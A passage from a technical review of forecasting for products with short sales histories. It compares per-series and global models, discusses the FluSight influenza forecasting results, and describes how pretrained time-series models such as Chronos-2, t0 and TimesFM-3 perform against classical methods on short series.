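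| Per-series TSB | 0.283 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Per-series LightGBM | 0.362 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| Per-series Croston | 0.620 | 13.57 | 7.52 |

Global LightGBM beat the per-series version on all three measures, but the comparison put the per-series version at a disadvantage. The models used lags of up to 52 weeks, so a product with 53 weeks of data supplied only one training row with every lag present. TSB was a stronger per-series model, and global LightGBM had no advantage over it on MASE, which gives every product equal weight.

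Neither method beat a weekly forecast of zero. This is unsurprising for MASE, because zero minimises the expected absolute error whenever a product has less than a 50% chance of selling in a given week. The weighted score uses squared errors, which the mean minimises, so zero should not have won on that score if the other forecasts had been at the right level. Demand fell by more than half between the first and last test periods, so methods that projected past demand forward probably forecast too much. The zero forecast is useless for deciding how much to produce over a quarter, and global LightGBM had a clear lead on 13-week totals.

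DeepAR, the other global model in the study, gave almost the same forecast for every product at each date. Mścisz had not tuned it and treats the result as a failed fit, not as evidence about the method. The failure still matters in practice because DeepAR's near-zero forecasts got a better weekly score than LightGBM's, so anyone looking only at the score would have missed it.

The study provides no direct evidence about new products. Mścisz required at least 92 weeks of records so that the same products could appear at all three dates. This left 1,200 of the 2,386 series and removed all the recent launches. The global model also used a product identifier as an input, and it would not have been trained on a new product's identifier.

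### Influenza admissions after one usable season

US hospital admissions for influenza are a real example of a time series with a short history. Every year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a challenge in which teams forecast influenza activity each week. By 2023, teams were forecasting weekly admissions in each state, as recorded by a reporting system that had started in 2020. The system's first two years fell in the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little influenza, so at the start of the 2023–24 season forecasters had only one normal season to learn from.

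In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) added two older sources of influenza data. One was the rate of laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions at selected hospitals. The other was an estimate of the share of outpatient visits due to influenza, calculated by multiplying the share of patients with flu-like symptoms by the share of positive tests. They did not use data from either source for the 2023–24 season.

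The method works as follows.

1. Convert admissions to a rate per 100,000 people, take the fourth root of every series so that peaks do not dominate, and put each location and source on a common scale.
2. Describe each past week by 114 inputs, including the source, location, week of the season, latest value and recent trend.
3. Train boosted trees on all sources and locations together to predict quantiles of the change from the latest value to the target week.
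4. Average these quantiles with those of two other models. One is a similar set of trees that cannot see the current level. The other is a linear autoregression with eight lags, trained only on the new admissions data, which shares its coefficients across locations and iterates to reach later weeks.

Although the model learns from all states, it forecasts Ohio from Ohio's own recent data.

FluSight is a particularly clean test because teams submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, Flusion was the only one of 28 eligible models to beat the agency's ensemble of submitted forecasts. A baseline that carried forward the latest value beat nine of the 28.

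After the season, Ray and colleagues retrained their models on less data to find out why Flusion had done well. The weighted interval score in the table is an average of the quantile losses defined earlier, over 23 quantile levels, so lower is better.

| Model | Training locations | Training sources | Score | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | all together | all three | 30.3 | 95% |
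| Boosted trees | one at a time | all three | 37.8 | 89% |
| Linear autoregression | all together | admissions only | 39.5 | 92% |
| Boosted trees | all together | admissions only | 41.5 | 84% |
| Latest value carried forward | one at a time | admissions only | 48.5 | 89% |

Removing the older sources raised the error of the boosted trees by 37%, and training each location separately raised it by 25%. When trained on only the short record, the linear model with shared coefficients did better than the trees, which suggests that the more flexible model needed the extra data. The full three-model ensemble scored 30.2, so the trees trained on all the data accounted for nearly all of its success.

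Apart from simple baselines, the comparison includes no model fitted to one state's admissions alone. Ray and colleagues thought they probably could not estimate their autoregression from one season in one location. Even their per-location trees were trained on three records of influenza in the same state.

Flusion also had unusually good data to borrow, because older records covered the same disease in the same places as the new admissions record. The older data did not have to match the new record closely. When Ray and colleagues left out their corrections for changes in testing and reporting, the trees' score improved slightly, from 30.3 to 29.1. Familiar patterns could also mislead the model. Several northern states had a second peak in February or March, but Flusion typically forecast a continued decline after the first.

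Other teams had similar success with older data. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* describes a team that used such data to extend the admissions record backwards. The team came fourth in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24, and could train its own boosted trees only because of the added history. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, later added the same kinds of records to an autoregressive model, citing Flusion as the inspiration.

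One winning season is still limited evidence. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that a model called Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 on the weighted interval score in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later, but 11th that year on a relative version of the score. Delphi's *season summary 2025* ranks a different model, PSI-PROF, first. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model was consistently best, though ensembles did better overall. The results from the retrained models are more informative than the ranking because they compare the same method on the same weeks with and without the borrowed data.

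### Results by series length and heterogeneity

Every test in this table forecast later values of series that the global models had already trained on.

| Study | Series length | Heterogeneity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewamalage and colleagues, short series | 18 to 60 steps | none | a global model on all five processes, narrowly on the seasonal one |
| Hewamalage and colleagues, long series | 180 to 600 steps | different coefficients for each series | per-series on linear processes, global on nonlinear ones |
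| M4, 2018 | monthly series from 42 months | many domains | shared network with per-series smoothing |
| Rangapuram and colleagues | 2 to 4 weeks, hourly | customers or roads in one system | shared network |
| Godahewa and colleagues | from 22 steps | varies by collection | average of global and per-series beat per-series on 7 of 8 |
| M5, 2020 | daily, several years | related products and stores | global boosted trees |
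| Spiliotis and co-authors | daily | products of one retailer | per-series boosted trees |
| Mścisz | 53 to 113 weeks | very irregular demand, one manufacturer | global boosted trees on totals, zero on weekly scores |
| Ray and colleagues | one usable season | states and three data sources | boosted trees pooled over both |

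## Pretrained models that forecast a new series without fitting

The global models compared so far were fitted to the collection they forecast or, in the influenza example, to older records of the same disease. A pretrained model has already been fitted to many kinds of public and synthetic series, so the shop can enter the green tea's sales and get a forecast without fitting anything. Even a shop that opened last month and has no sales of older products to pool can do this.

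### What the training collection contains

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on about 50 million series made by blending real series from 23 public data sets. They added 10 million simulated single series and about 12 million simulated groups of related series. The real data cover electricity, weather, traffic, web page views and cloud computing, and include series from the M4 competition. None of the data sets is specifically from retail.

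Real series in the pretraining data seem to add little accuracy. Ansari and colleagues also trained a version of their model on synthetic data alone and compared the two on Chronos-Bench-II, a benchmark of 27 forecasting tasks. The skill scores, which give the average percentage reduction in weighted quantile loss relative to the seasonal naive forecast, were 45.8% with real and synthetic data and 45.3% with synthetic data alone. The model apparently learns a general way of forecasting from a history that transfers to new series, as did the network trained only on simulated exponential smoothing series.

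Using a pretrained model is similar to using a per-series method. AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2* compares the Chronos models to ARIMA and exponential smoothing because all the computation happens at forecast time.

However, such a model hasn't been trained on this shop's data. A global model fitted to the shop's products can learn that tea sells well in December if the week of the year is one of its inputs. Chronos-2 doesn't receive dates or the sampling frequency unless the user adds them as covariates (additional input series). Without them, the same six numbers produce the same forecast whether they are weekly tea sales or hourly readings from a power line. Any information that December is approaching must come from the tea's own history or from other series that the shop supplies.

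### A 24-week series inside the model

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of pretrained models that process a series in much the same way as Chronos-2. Suppose the green tea now has 24 weeks of sales, with a mean of 15 packets and a standard deviation of 3.

1. The model scales the sales so that products of different sizes look alike. It subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which hardly changes ordinary values but compresses extreme ones:

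$$\tilde{y} = \operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

When the mean and standard deviation come from the whole history, a week of 18 packets becomes 0.88, and a promotional week of 45 packets, ten standard deviations above the mean, becomes 3.0. Chronos-2 uses the whole history, while t0 scales each week with the mean and standard deviation of the weeks up to that point.

2. The model divides the series into patches, which are blocks of consecutive values. A t0 patch has 32 steps, so the model adds eight empty steps before the tea's first week and gets one patch. Chronos-2 uses patches of 16 steps. It also adds eight empty steps and gets two patches, the first of them half empty. A mask marks the added steps as unobserved, so the model can distinguish them from weeks with no sales.

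3. A small network converts each patch into a vector. For t0, its input is 32 scaled values, their 32 positions in the patch and the 32 entries of the mask. In the smaller released model, t0-alpha, the vector has 512 numbers.

4. Attention layers let patches exchange information. Each patch's vector receives a weighted average of vectors from the same series, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The tea has only one observed patch in t0, so attention has no earlier patch to compare it with. The small network and the layers that follow must find any trend or repeated pattern within that patch.

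5. The last layer outputs quantiles on the scaled values. t0-alpha predicts five quantiles for each of the next 32 weeks, of which the shop uses four weeks. The model then reverses the scaling:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma \sinh(\hat{z}).$$

An output of $\hat{z} = 0.5$ becomes 16.6 packets.

The available quantiles also differ between models. Chronos-2 outputs levels from 0.01 to 0.99. t0-alpha predicts levels only up to 0.9, and its software returns the 0.9 quantile for any higher request. When Meyer and colleagues requested the 0.99 quantile across the GIFT-Eval benchmark, only 89% of outcomes fell below the returned value. A shop that used this value to set safety stock would run out about ten times as often as intended.

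TimesFM-3, which Google Research released for forecasting several series jointly, has a related design. Meyer and colleagues report that it alternates attention over time with attention across series. Each output patch is longer than the step to the next one, so neighbouring patches overlap, and the model blends the overlapping forecasts. Its developers trained it by blanking runs of consecutive patches, which the network had to fill in or forecast past. t0 is trained the same way and treats the forecast horizon as one more blank run. Mistral points out that blanking values during training also removes them from the context for later forecasts. Timestral avoids this problem by using separate forecast tokens, which keep the full history available.

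Patch size affects accuracy on short series. When Ansari and colleagues reduced the patch size from 16 to 8, the skill score for MASE on Chronos-Bench-II rose from 25.0% to 28.2%. When they changed the learning rate, the score only varied between 24.7% and 26.5%, so the improvement is probably not just variation between training runs. On GIFT-Eval, which has longer series, the smaller patches lowered the score from 28.1% to 24.7%. The standard size is a compromise that seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on short histories.

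Scaling causes a more basic problem when there are only a few observations. Suppose the tea has two weeks of sales, 12 and 15 packets. After Chronos-2 subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they become −1 and 1. Sales of 12 and 13 packets also become −1 and 1. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same scaled forecast, but reversing the scaling makes the range between quantiles three times as wide in the first case. A chance difference between two weeks sets the width of the forecast range, much as it can set the denominator of MASE.

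Ansari and colleagues warn that Chronos-2's performance deteriorates with fewer than about ten observations, and the tea originally had only six weekly ones. Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha with shorter histories on twelve tasks. When they lowered the maximum input from 8,192 values to the latest 64, the error rose by 42% on hourly series but by 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four days cover nine weekly cycles, while 64 hours cover less than three days. The result is encouraging for short daily records, but 64 observations are more than ten times as many as the tea had.

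### Grouping related series in Chronos-2

The shop could also give Chronos-2 the sales of related products, such as its black tea, as inputs alongside the green tea. This is cross-learning in context, and Chronos-2 does it with group attention. Time attention first processes each series separately. Group attention then combines the vectors of all series in the group at the same patch position. In one attention head, the update to series $i$ is

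$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W x_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of series $j$ at that position. The matrix $W$ is fixed after pretraining. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger when the vectors of the two series match well, by a measure that the network also learned in pretraining. Chronos-2 has several heads in each of twelve blocks, so it repeats this exchange many times. If the green tea is the only series in its group, all the weight falls on the tea itself and the forecast is univariate.

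A grouped Chronos-2 forecast for the green tea can respond to a jump in black tea sales without retraining, unlike the pooled regression's forecast. The table compares grouping with fitting a global model.

| | Global model fitted to the shop's products | Products grouped in Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the other products | determine the parameters | serve as inputs |
| After the forecast | their influence remains in the parameters | the shop must supply them again |
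| Number of products | all 498 can contribute | training used groups of up to 32, with benefits seen up to about 256 |
| What the model can compare | windows from any date | mainly values at the same patch position |

The last row matters for product launches. If the shop supplies three years of sales for its old products and lines the series up by date, the tea's six weeks share a patch position with the old products' most recent weeks, while the old products' launches lie about nine patches earlier. Time attention can carry some information forward from those patches, but group attention never directly compares the tea's launch with the earlier ones. A global model trained on the first weeks of every launch does make that comparison.

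In the original report, Ansari and colleagues found that sharing information within groups was especially helpful on Chronos-Bench-II, and attributed this to the benchmark's short histories. In 17 of its 27 tasks, the series average fewer than 300 observations. The October 2026 version gives figures for a related experiment, in which Ansari and colleagues trained a second model without group attention. The table shows skill scores based on quantile losses. fev-bench is a set of 100 tasks, many of which include covariates.

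| Benchmark | With group attention | Without | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bench-II | 45.8% | 44.1% | 3.0% |
| GIFT-Eval | 50.1% | 49.0% | 2.2% |
| fev-bench | 46.9% | 43.6% | 5.9% |

The gain is larger on the short benchmark than on GIFT-Eval, but still modest. The larger gain on fev-bench probably comes mostly from covariates, which also reach the forecast through group attention. In the original report, tasks with covariates gained most from grouping, while tasks with several related targets gained little. The second model learned to forecast without group attention, so the experiment differs from switching it off in a finished model.

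Meyer and colleagues provide indirect evidence that grouping helps when data are scarce. They randomly deleted three quarters of the observations from the histories in their twelve tasks. The error rose by 27% for Chronos-2, 50% for TiRex (another pretrained model) and 56% for t0-alpha. They attribute part of Chronos-2's advantage to joint forecasting, since the remaining values in one series can make up for gaps in another. A new product differs from these series because its missing weeks all come at the start, so it has no older observations of its own.

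### When the examples come from other times

In *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context*, Fore, Inder and colleagues (2026) examined which part of group attention produces the gains. They used records from two tide gauge networks, a climate station network and two sets of electricity loads. Some groups contained eight stations or regions over the same dates. Others contained eight separate periods from one station, as when a user supplies past examples of the same process. They tested both kinds of group with inputs of 204 and 320 steps, which gave 20 settings.

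They left the rest of Chronos-2 unchanged and replaced the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ at forecast time in four ways:

1. Each series gave all the weight to itself, as in a univariate forecast.
2. All eight series received equal weight.
3. The model's own weights applied, but in random order among the other series.
4. The model's own weights applied unchanged.

Equal weights lowered the error relative to univariate forecasts in 18 of the 20 settings. Fore and colleagues measured the effect of the learned weights by comparing the fourth version with the third, which isolates whether it matters which series gets which weight. For groups observed over the same dates, the learned weights helped in eight of ten settings, though the benefit was clear only for tides. For groups made of different periods, the learned weights did material harm in eight of ten settings, and in four of those, complete group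 attention was worse than univariate forecasting. The largest loss was 15.4%, for European electricity loads with the longer input.

The likely cause is that group attention compares values at the same patch position. If one example begins at high tide and another at low tide, the same position covers different parts of the cycle. Fore and colleagues tested this by choosing periods that started a whole number of cycles apart. The table gives average changes as a percentage of the univariate error; positive numbers mean lower error. For the last column, they made the weights equal in only the first of the twelve blocks.

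| Group | Effect of learned weights | Chronos-2 as released | Equal weights in first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different stations, same dates | +2.9 | +7.1 | +5.4 |
| One station, different periods | −7.4 | −0.7 | +6.5 |
| One station, different periods, cycles aligned | −0.8 | +5.6 | +8.2 |

Alignment removed most of the harm, and no aligned setting did worse than univariate use. Pacific tides were a partial exception, perhaps because they have two strong cycles and Fore and colleagues aligned only one. Equalising the first block also worked, but equalising all twelve blocks helped less, so the learned weights must be useful in later blocks. The experiments show where the problem arises but not what the first block computes.

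These results are relevant to both ways a shop can group a new tea with older products. One way is to align the products by date, so that the green tea's six weeks are matched with the same six weeks of the other teas. This resembles the groups of different stations, where the released model did well on average. It also puts every product at the same point in the year, and the older teas' longer histories include past Decembers.

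The shop can instead align products by weeks since launch, comparing the tea's first six weeks with the first six weeks of earlier launches. This helps a forecaster account for early curiosity or slow take-up, but it resembles the riskier groups because a tea launched in September and one launched in March are at different points in the yearly cycle. With daily data, launches on different weekdays would also put the weekly cycles out of step. The shop could reduce the problem by choosing earlier launches from the same season and starting every series on the same weekday.

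The shop also knows what earlier teas sold in weeks seven to ten. The examples in these experiments lacked such information. Fore and colleagues had the model forecast all eight periods, so its input didn't show how any of the examples continued. Chronos-2 accepts covariates with known future values, so the shop could enter the first ten weeks of each earlier launch as covariates for the new tea. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

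Their inputs were also much longer than the tea's, and most of their series have strong daily or tidal cycles. Six weekly values do not reveal a yearly cycle, so misalignment could do less harm, or the model could have too little information to choose sensible weights. Cross-learning is off by default in Chronos-2, and Ansari and colleagues recommend testing past forecasts with and without it. For a new product, that means testing on older launches.

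### Static attributes and series with no past values

For the coffee, the shop has only static attributes and inputs known in advance. Chronos-2 does not support static attributes, and Meyer and colleagues leave support for them in t0 to future work. Mistral says Timestral accepts past-only covariates, covariates with known future values, and categorical covariates, but its examples of categorical covariates, the day of the week and the state of a machine, both change over time. TimesFM-3 also accepts covariates. Before relying on Timestral or TimesFM-3 for a launch, the shop would need to check whether the model can use a fixed product category.

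Entering the category as a constant covariate doesn't get around the restriction in Chronos-2 or t0, because both models subtract each covariate's mean before using it. A category coded as 3 every week becomes a row of zeros, and so does one coded as 7. The shop can still use the category outside the network to decide which products to group with the new one. Ansari and colleagues suggest such grouping by metadata as a possible approach to cold starts.

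Covariates that change over time, such as planned prices and holidays, can help a great deal. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without covariates on 30 fev-bench tasks where some future covariate values were known. The covariates raised the skill score from 36.7% to 43.0%, although 11 of the tasks got worse. On daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error by 43%. But those series had about 940 days of history, long enough to contain many promotions. If a new product has never been on promotion, a model can't learn from its sales history how customers respond to one.

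When the coffee has no past sales, Chronos-2 and t0 have the same scale problem as the global models described earlier, because there is no $\mu$ or $\sigma$ for reversing the scaling. Software could avoid an error by using default values such as 0 and 1, but the forecasts would not be in packets per week. Grouping the coffee with other products doesn't help, because the model scales each series separately. A single observation isn't enough either, because its standard deviation is zero.

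In the October 2026 version, Ansari and colleagues call support for static information vital for extreme cold starts. Their example is forecasting the flow of a river with no gauge from the weather and fixed properties of the basin, such as its soil. For the coffee, the shop still needs a method like those described earlier, which predict the level from attributes. It could combine the predicted level with a pattern from a pretrained model, but would have to test the combination on its own past launches.

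### Benchmark standings in autumn 2026

Public leaderboards compare pretrained models on the benchmarks GIFT-Eval (97 tasks) and fev-bench (100 tasks). On 22 September 2026, Meyer and colleagues compiled the results below for models used without fitting. The GIFT-Eval columns give the model's error divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so 0.456 means an error about 54% lower.

| Model | GIFT-Eval, quantile error | GIFT-Eval, MASE | fev-bench, skill score |
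|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| t0-beta | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3% |

TimesFM-3 led both fev-bench and GIFT-Eval, and t0-beta was third on both. Chronos-2 was second on fev-bench but ninth on GIFT-Eval by quantile error. On 15 October, Mistral released Timestral, which ranked first on both benchmarks among pretrained models used without fitting. Its largest version has 209 million parameters, compared with 331 million for TimesFM-3. Its 28-million-parameter version also beat Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval.

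Models often rank differently on individual tasks than they do on average. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) reports that t0-beta had a lower average than Chronos-2 on fev-bench but beat it on 43 of the 100 tasks. It also beat TimesFM-3 on 25. A shop that chose a model by its average rank could therefore easily miss the best one for its own data.

For new products, the main limitation of these benchmarks is that most of their series are too long. Only four of the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks have series that average fewer than 100 observations, and the shortest average is 37. If a model cut its error by 10% on all four, its overall score would improve by 0.4%. On fev-bench, ten tasks have a median length below 100, and the shortest median is 21, for yearly tourism figures. Neither benchmark has a task where the typical series is as short as the tea's six weeks of history, or one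 where every series starts empty, like the coffee's.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about the value of static attributes. Nineteen fev-bench tasks include them, yet Chronos-2 and t0-beta ranked second and third in September without using any. An established product's sales history already shows how much it sells, so knowing its category improves the forecast much less than it would for the coffee.

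## Pretrained and classical methods compared on short series

Forecasting leaderboards compare pretrained models mostly with one another and mostly on long series. To choose between a pretrained model and ARIMA for a product with a short history, a shop needs tests on short series that no pretrained model has been trained on. Such tests are scarce, partly because developers have used most public data for training.

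### Test data that models have trained on

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data sets used for 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the 401 data sets they identified had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Teams often test their models on data that other teams used for training. For example, Lag-Llama was trained partly on Australian electricity demand, which was held out to test Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to spot because copies of the same data circulate under different names and at different sampling frequencies.

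The best evidence on how much overlap between training and test data matters comes from GIFT-Eval, which compared two versions of the Moirai model. One version's training data included 0.1% of the test data, and the other's included none. The first version's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long horizons. Its advantage was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. However, the two versions were trained on different collections, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

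A model can also benefit from related series that cover the test period, as in the earlier example of the heatwave that cut sales of all hot drinks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. The mean absolute error up to 1 May was 217 points when the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and 190 when it ran through 2020. The version with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two versions were equally accurate.

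Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues conclude that a clean test needs new data, all recorded after the last training observation of any model compared. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large these effects are in most real evaluations. For the shop, the direction of the effects matters more than their size. No model can have trained on the sales of a new tea, so benchmark scores may make pretrained models look better than they will be at forecasting those sales.

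### Nine simulated processes

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical per-series methods on new series simulated from nine known processes. They generated 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all, and every method forecast the next 12 steps. The protocol, which fixed the processes, methods, tests and five hypotheses, dates from 22 minutes before the first forecast, though its first public copy appeared a day later. Many of the follow-up checks described below came after the main results.

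The classical methods were automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing, which choose their own form, as well as Theta, the average of these three, and the naive rules. On the two seasonal processes, the classical methods received the season length of 12 steps, while TimesFM-3 received only the series values. People normally use these methods this way, since a forecaster knows when data are monthly. The missing season length does not seem to have put TimesFM-3 at much of a disadvantage, because its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal settings when Ebrahim and colleagues supplied the month of the year as a covariate.

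The table gives the average MASE for series of 24 observations. The naive column uses the seasonal rule for the two seasonal processes and the last value for the others.

| Process | Naive | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, one lag | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| One lag and one past error | 1.91 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| ARIMA with drift | 4.41 | 4.89 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
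| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Level with one sudden jump | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Growth that levels off | 5.42 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| One lag, changing volatility | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.32 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error on four of the nine processes, the naive rules on three, and exponential smoothing and ARIMA on one each. TimesFM-3's result on intermittent demand is weaker than it looks, for reasons given below. Except on the two seasonal processes, the differences in error between TimesFM-3 and the better classical methods were mostly small.

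ARIMA trails slightly on the simple processes, largely because it has to choose its orders (the numbers of lags and past errors). Ebrahim and colleagues also fitted an ARIMA model with the correct orders, which left only the coefficients to estimate. On the one-lag autoregression with 24 observations, this model's MASE was 1.35, compared with 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, choosing the orders from 24 observations raised the error by 10% to 14%. Across all series lengths, the model with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 settings. A forecaster who knows the form of the process therefore has little to gain from pretraining, but 24 observations are rarely enough to identify that form.

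### Two seasonal cycles

The large failures occurred on the seasonal processes, where 24 observations cover only two cycles. On data generated by an exponential smoothing model, exponential smoothing had an error of 3.03, even with the correct season length. This was 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive (1.14), which copies the previous year's values. TimesFM-3 scored 1.15.

This is because it chose a non-seasonal form for all 200 series. On the seasonal ARIMA process, it chose a seasonal form for 8.5% of the series. Automatic ARIMA chose a non-seasonal form for every series from both processes.

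The selection criterion explains why. The software uses the AICc, a version of the AIC with an extra penalty for small samples. For $n$ observations, $k$ parameters and a sum of squared one-step errors $S$, it is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{AICc} = n \log S + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

Exponential smoothing with only a level has three parameters, counting the noise variance. A monthly season adds twelve more. With 24 observations, the penalties for the two forms are 7 and 90, so the seasonal form is selected only if it reduces the squared error by a factor of more than $e^{83/24}$, or about 32. With 48 observations, the penalties are 6.5 and 45, and a factor of 2.2 is enough. In the simulation, with 48 observations, a seasonal form was selected on at least 98% of the series for exponential smoothing and on all of them for ARIMA.

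ARIMA also runs short of data because subtracting the value from a year earlier leaves only 12 of 24 observations. Imposing the right form is difficult too. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave ARIMA the correct seasonal orders, the fit failed to converge on 156 of 200 series.

Ebrahim and colleagues ran the standard R package on the same series, and it also missed the seasonality. Its exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.30 and almost never chose a seasonal form. This is easy to overlook, because a shop that sets the season to 12 would assume that the software is using it. The shop should check whether the fitted model is seasonal, and compare its forecasts with last year's values, before relying on an automatic method with two years of data.

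### More than two cycles

With more data the ranking changed. The next table continues the comparison on the two seasonal processes.

| Process | Length | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Exponential smoothing | 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
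| Exponential smoothing | 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Exponential smoothing | 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With four or more cycles of history, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and 4% to 12% lower on the other process. Even seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA process at every length. The figure of 2.41 for exponential smoothing is the result of a software failure, since the R package gave 1.04 on the same series.

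A similar reversal occurred in the Iowa City electricity forecasts, where ARIMA did badly with two years of data and best with seven. The simulated data suit ARIMA unusually well, because real series seldom follow one equation for 200 months. When Ebrahim and colleagues added outliers to the histories, ARIMA's lead on the seasonal ARIMA process shrank to 15% and 5% at two of the three longer lengths, and it lost the lead at the third.

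### What the worst cases measure

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and one of the classical methods had the lowest in the other 20. TimesFM-3 clearly beat every classical method except automatic ARIMA, against which it had 11 significant wins and 9 losses. Ebrahim and colleagues put more weight on how badly each method could fail. For each combination, they divided a method's average MASE by the best method's, then took the method's largest ratio across all combinations.

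TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.31, on the seasonal ARIMA process with 200 observations. ARIMA's worst was 2.22, on the same process with 24 observations, where it scored 2.28 and seasonal naive scored 1.03. Exponential smoothing's worst was 3.50. The naive rules' worst was 5.65, because repeating the last value does badly on a growth curve. The other pretrained models did not share TimesFM-3's resistance to large failures, and their worst ratios were similar to ARIMA's or higher: 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Chronos model.

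The ratios also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. In one follow-up, with random parameters for each series, the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of receiving the season length. The test needs three cycles, so with 24 observations seasonal naive fell back to repeating the last value, and its error on the seasonal ARIMA process rose from 1.09 to 4.26. ARIMA's error there stayed at 2.30, but its worst ratio over all settings dropped to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, because seasonal naive had become less accurate. ARIMA looks fragile largely because it fails to match seasonal naive, a simple rule that the forecaster could have used anyway.

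For a shop with 500 products and no statistician, a method that rarely fails badly is attractive, even if it is seldom the best. TimesFM-3 is also fast, taking about 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA. But the licence for its weights forbids commercial use, so the shop would need a separate agreement with Google. The shop could use TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2 freely, but their worst cases resemble ARIMA's.

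Forecast intervals also matter for stock. On average across the processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every length, whereas the classical intervals were too narrow with 24 observations. After a sudden jump in level, the classical intervals became so wide that they contained at least 97% of outcomes, and TimesFM-3's were about half as wide. In individual settings, however, the coverage of TimesFM-3's intervals ranged from 58% to 92%.

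### Irregular demand and distant horizons

In the simulated intermittent demand, about 70% of the values are zero. TimesFM-3 had a MASE 22% to 27% lower than the best general-purpose classical method. Forecasting zero every time did better still, with a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72 across the four series lengths, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3. As in the label manufacturer's data, forecasts near zero get a low MASE, even though a shop that ordered according to TimesFM-3's median forecast would keep running out of stock.

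Its full forecast distribution is more useful. Averaging its nine quantiles gave point forecasts with almost no bias. But using the quantiles of the series' own history as the forecast gave a slightly lower quantile loss at every length, 0.31 against 0.33 with 24 observations. The simulated data are the best case for this rule, because demand is independent from one period to the next and the past contains nothing else to learn. The other pretrained models gave similar results.

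TimesFM-3's worst-case advantage also disappeared at long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues generated the series again with 48 future steps and excluded the growth process from the ratios. TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.39 over steps 13 to 24, compared with 1.60 for ARIMA. Over steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA.

For the growth process, both pretrained models forecast a decline that nothing in the process would cause. With 200 observations, the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecasts began, but by step 48 the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. Repeating the last value was almost exactly right. This does not affect a four-week order of tea, but a shop that uses weekly forecasts to negotiate a year's supply should compare the forecasts for later weeks with the current level.

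### Real series with shortened histories

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They repeated the forecasts using only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations of each history. They still calculated the MASE denominator from the full history, which avoids the scoring problem with short records described at the start. The average in the table is across Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

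| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
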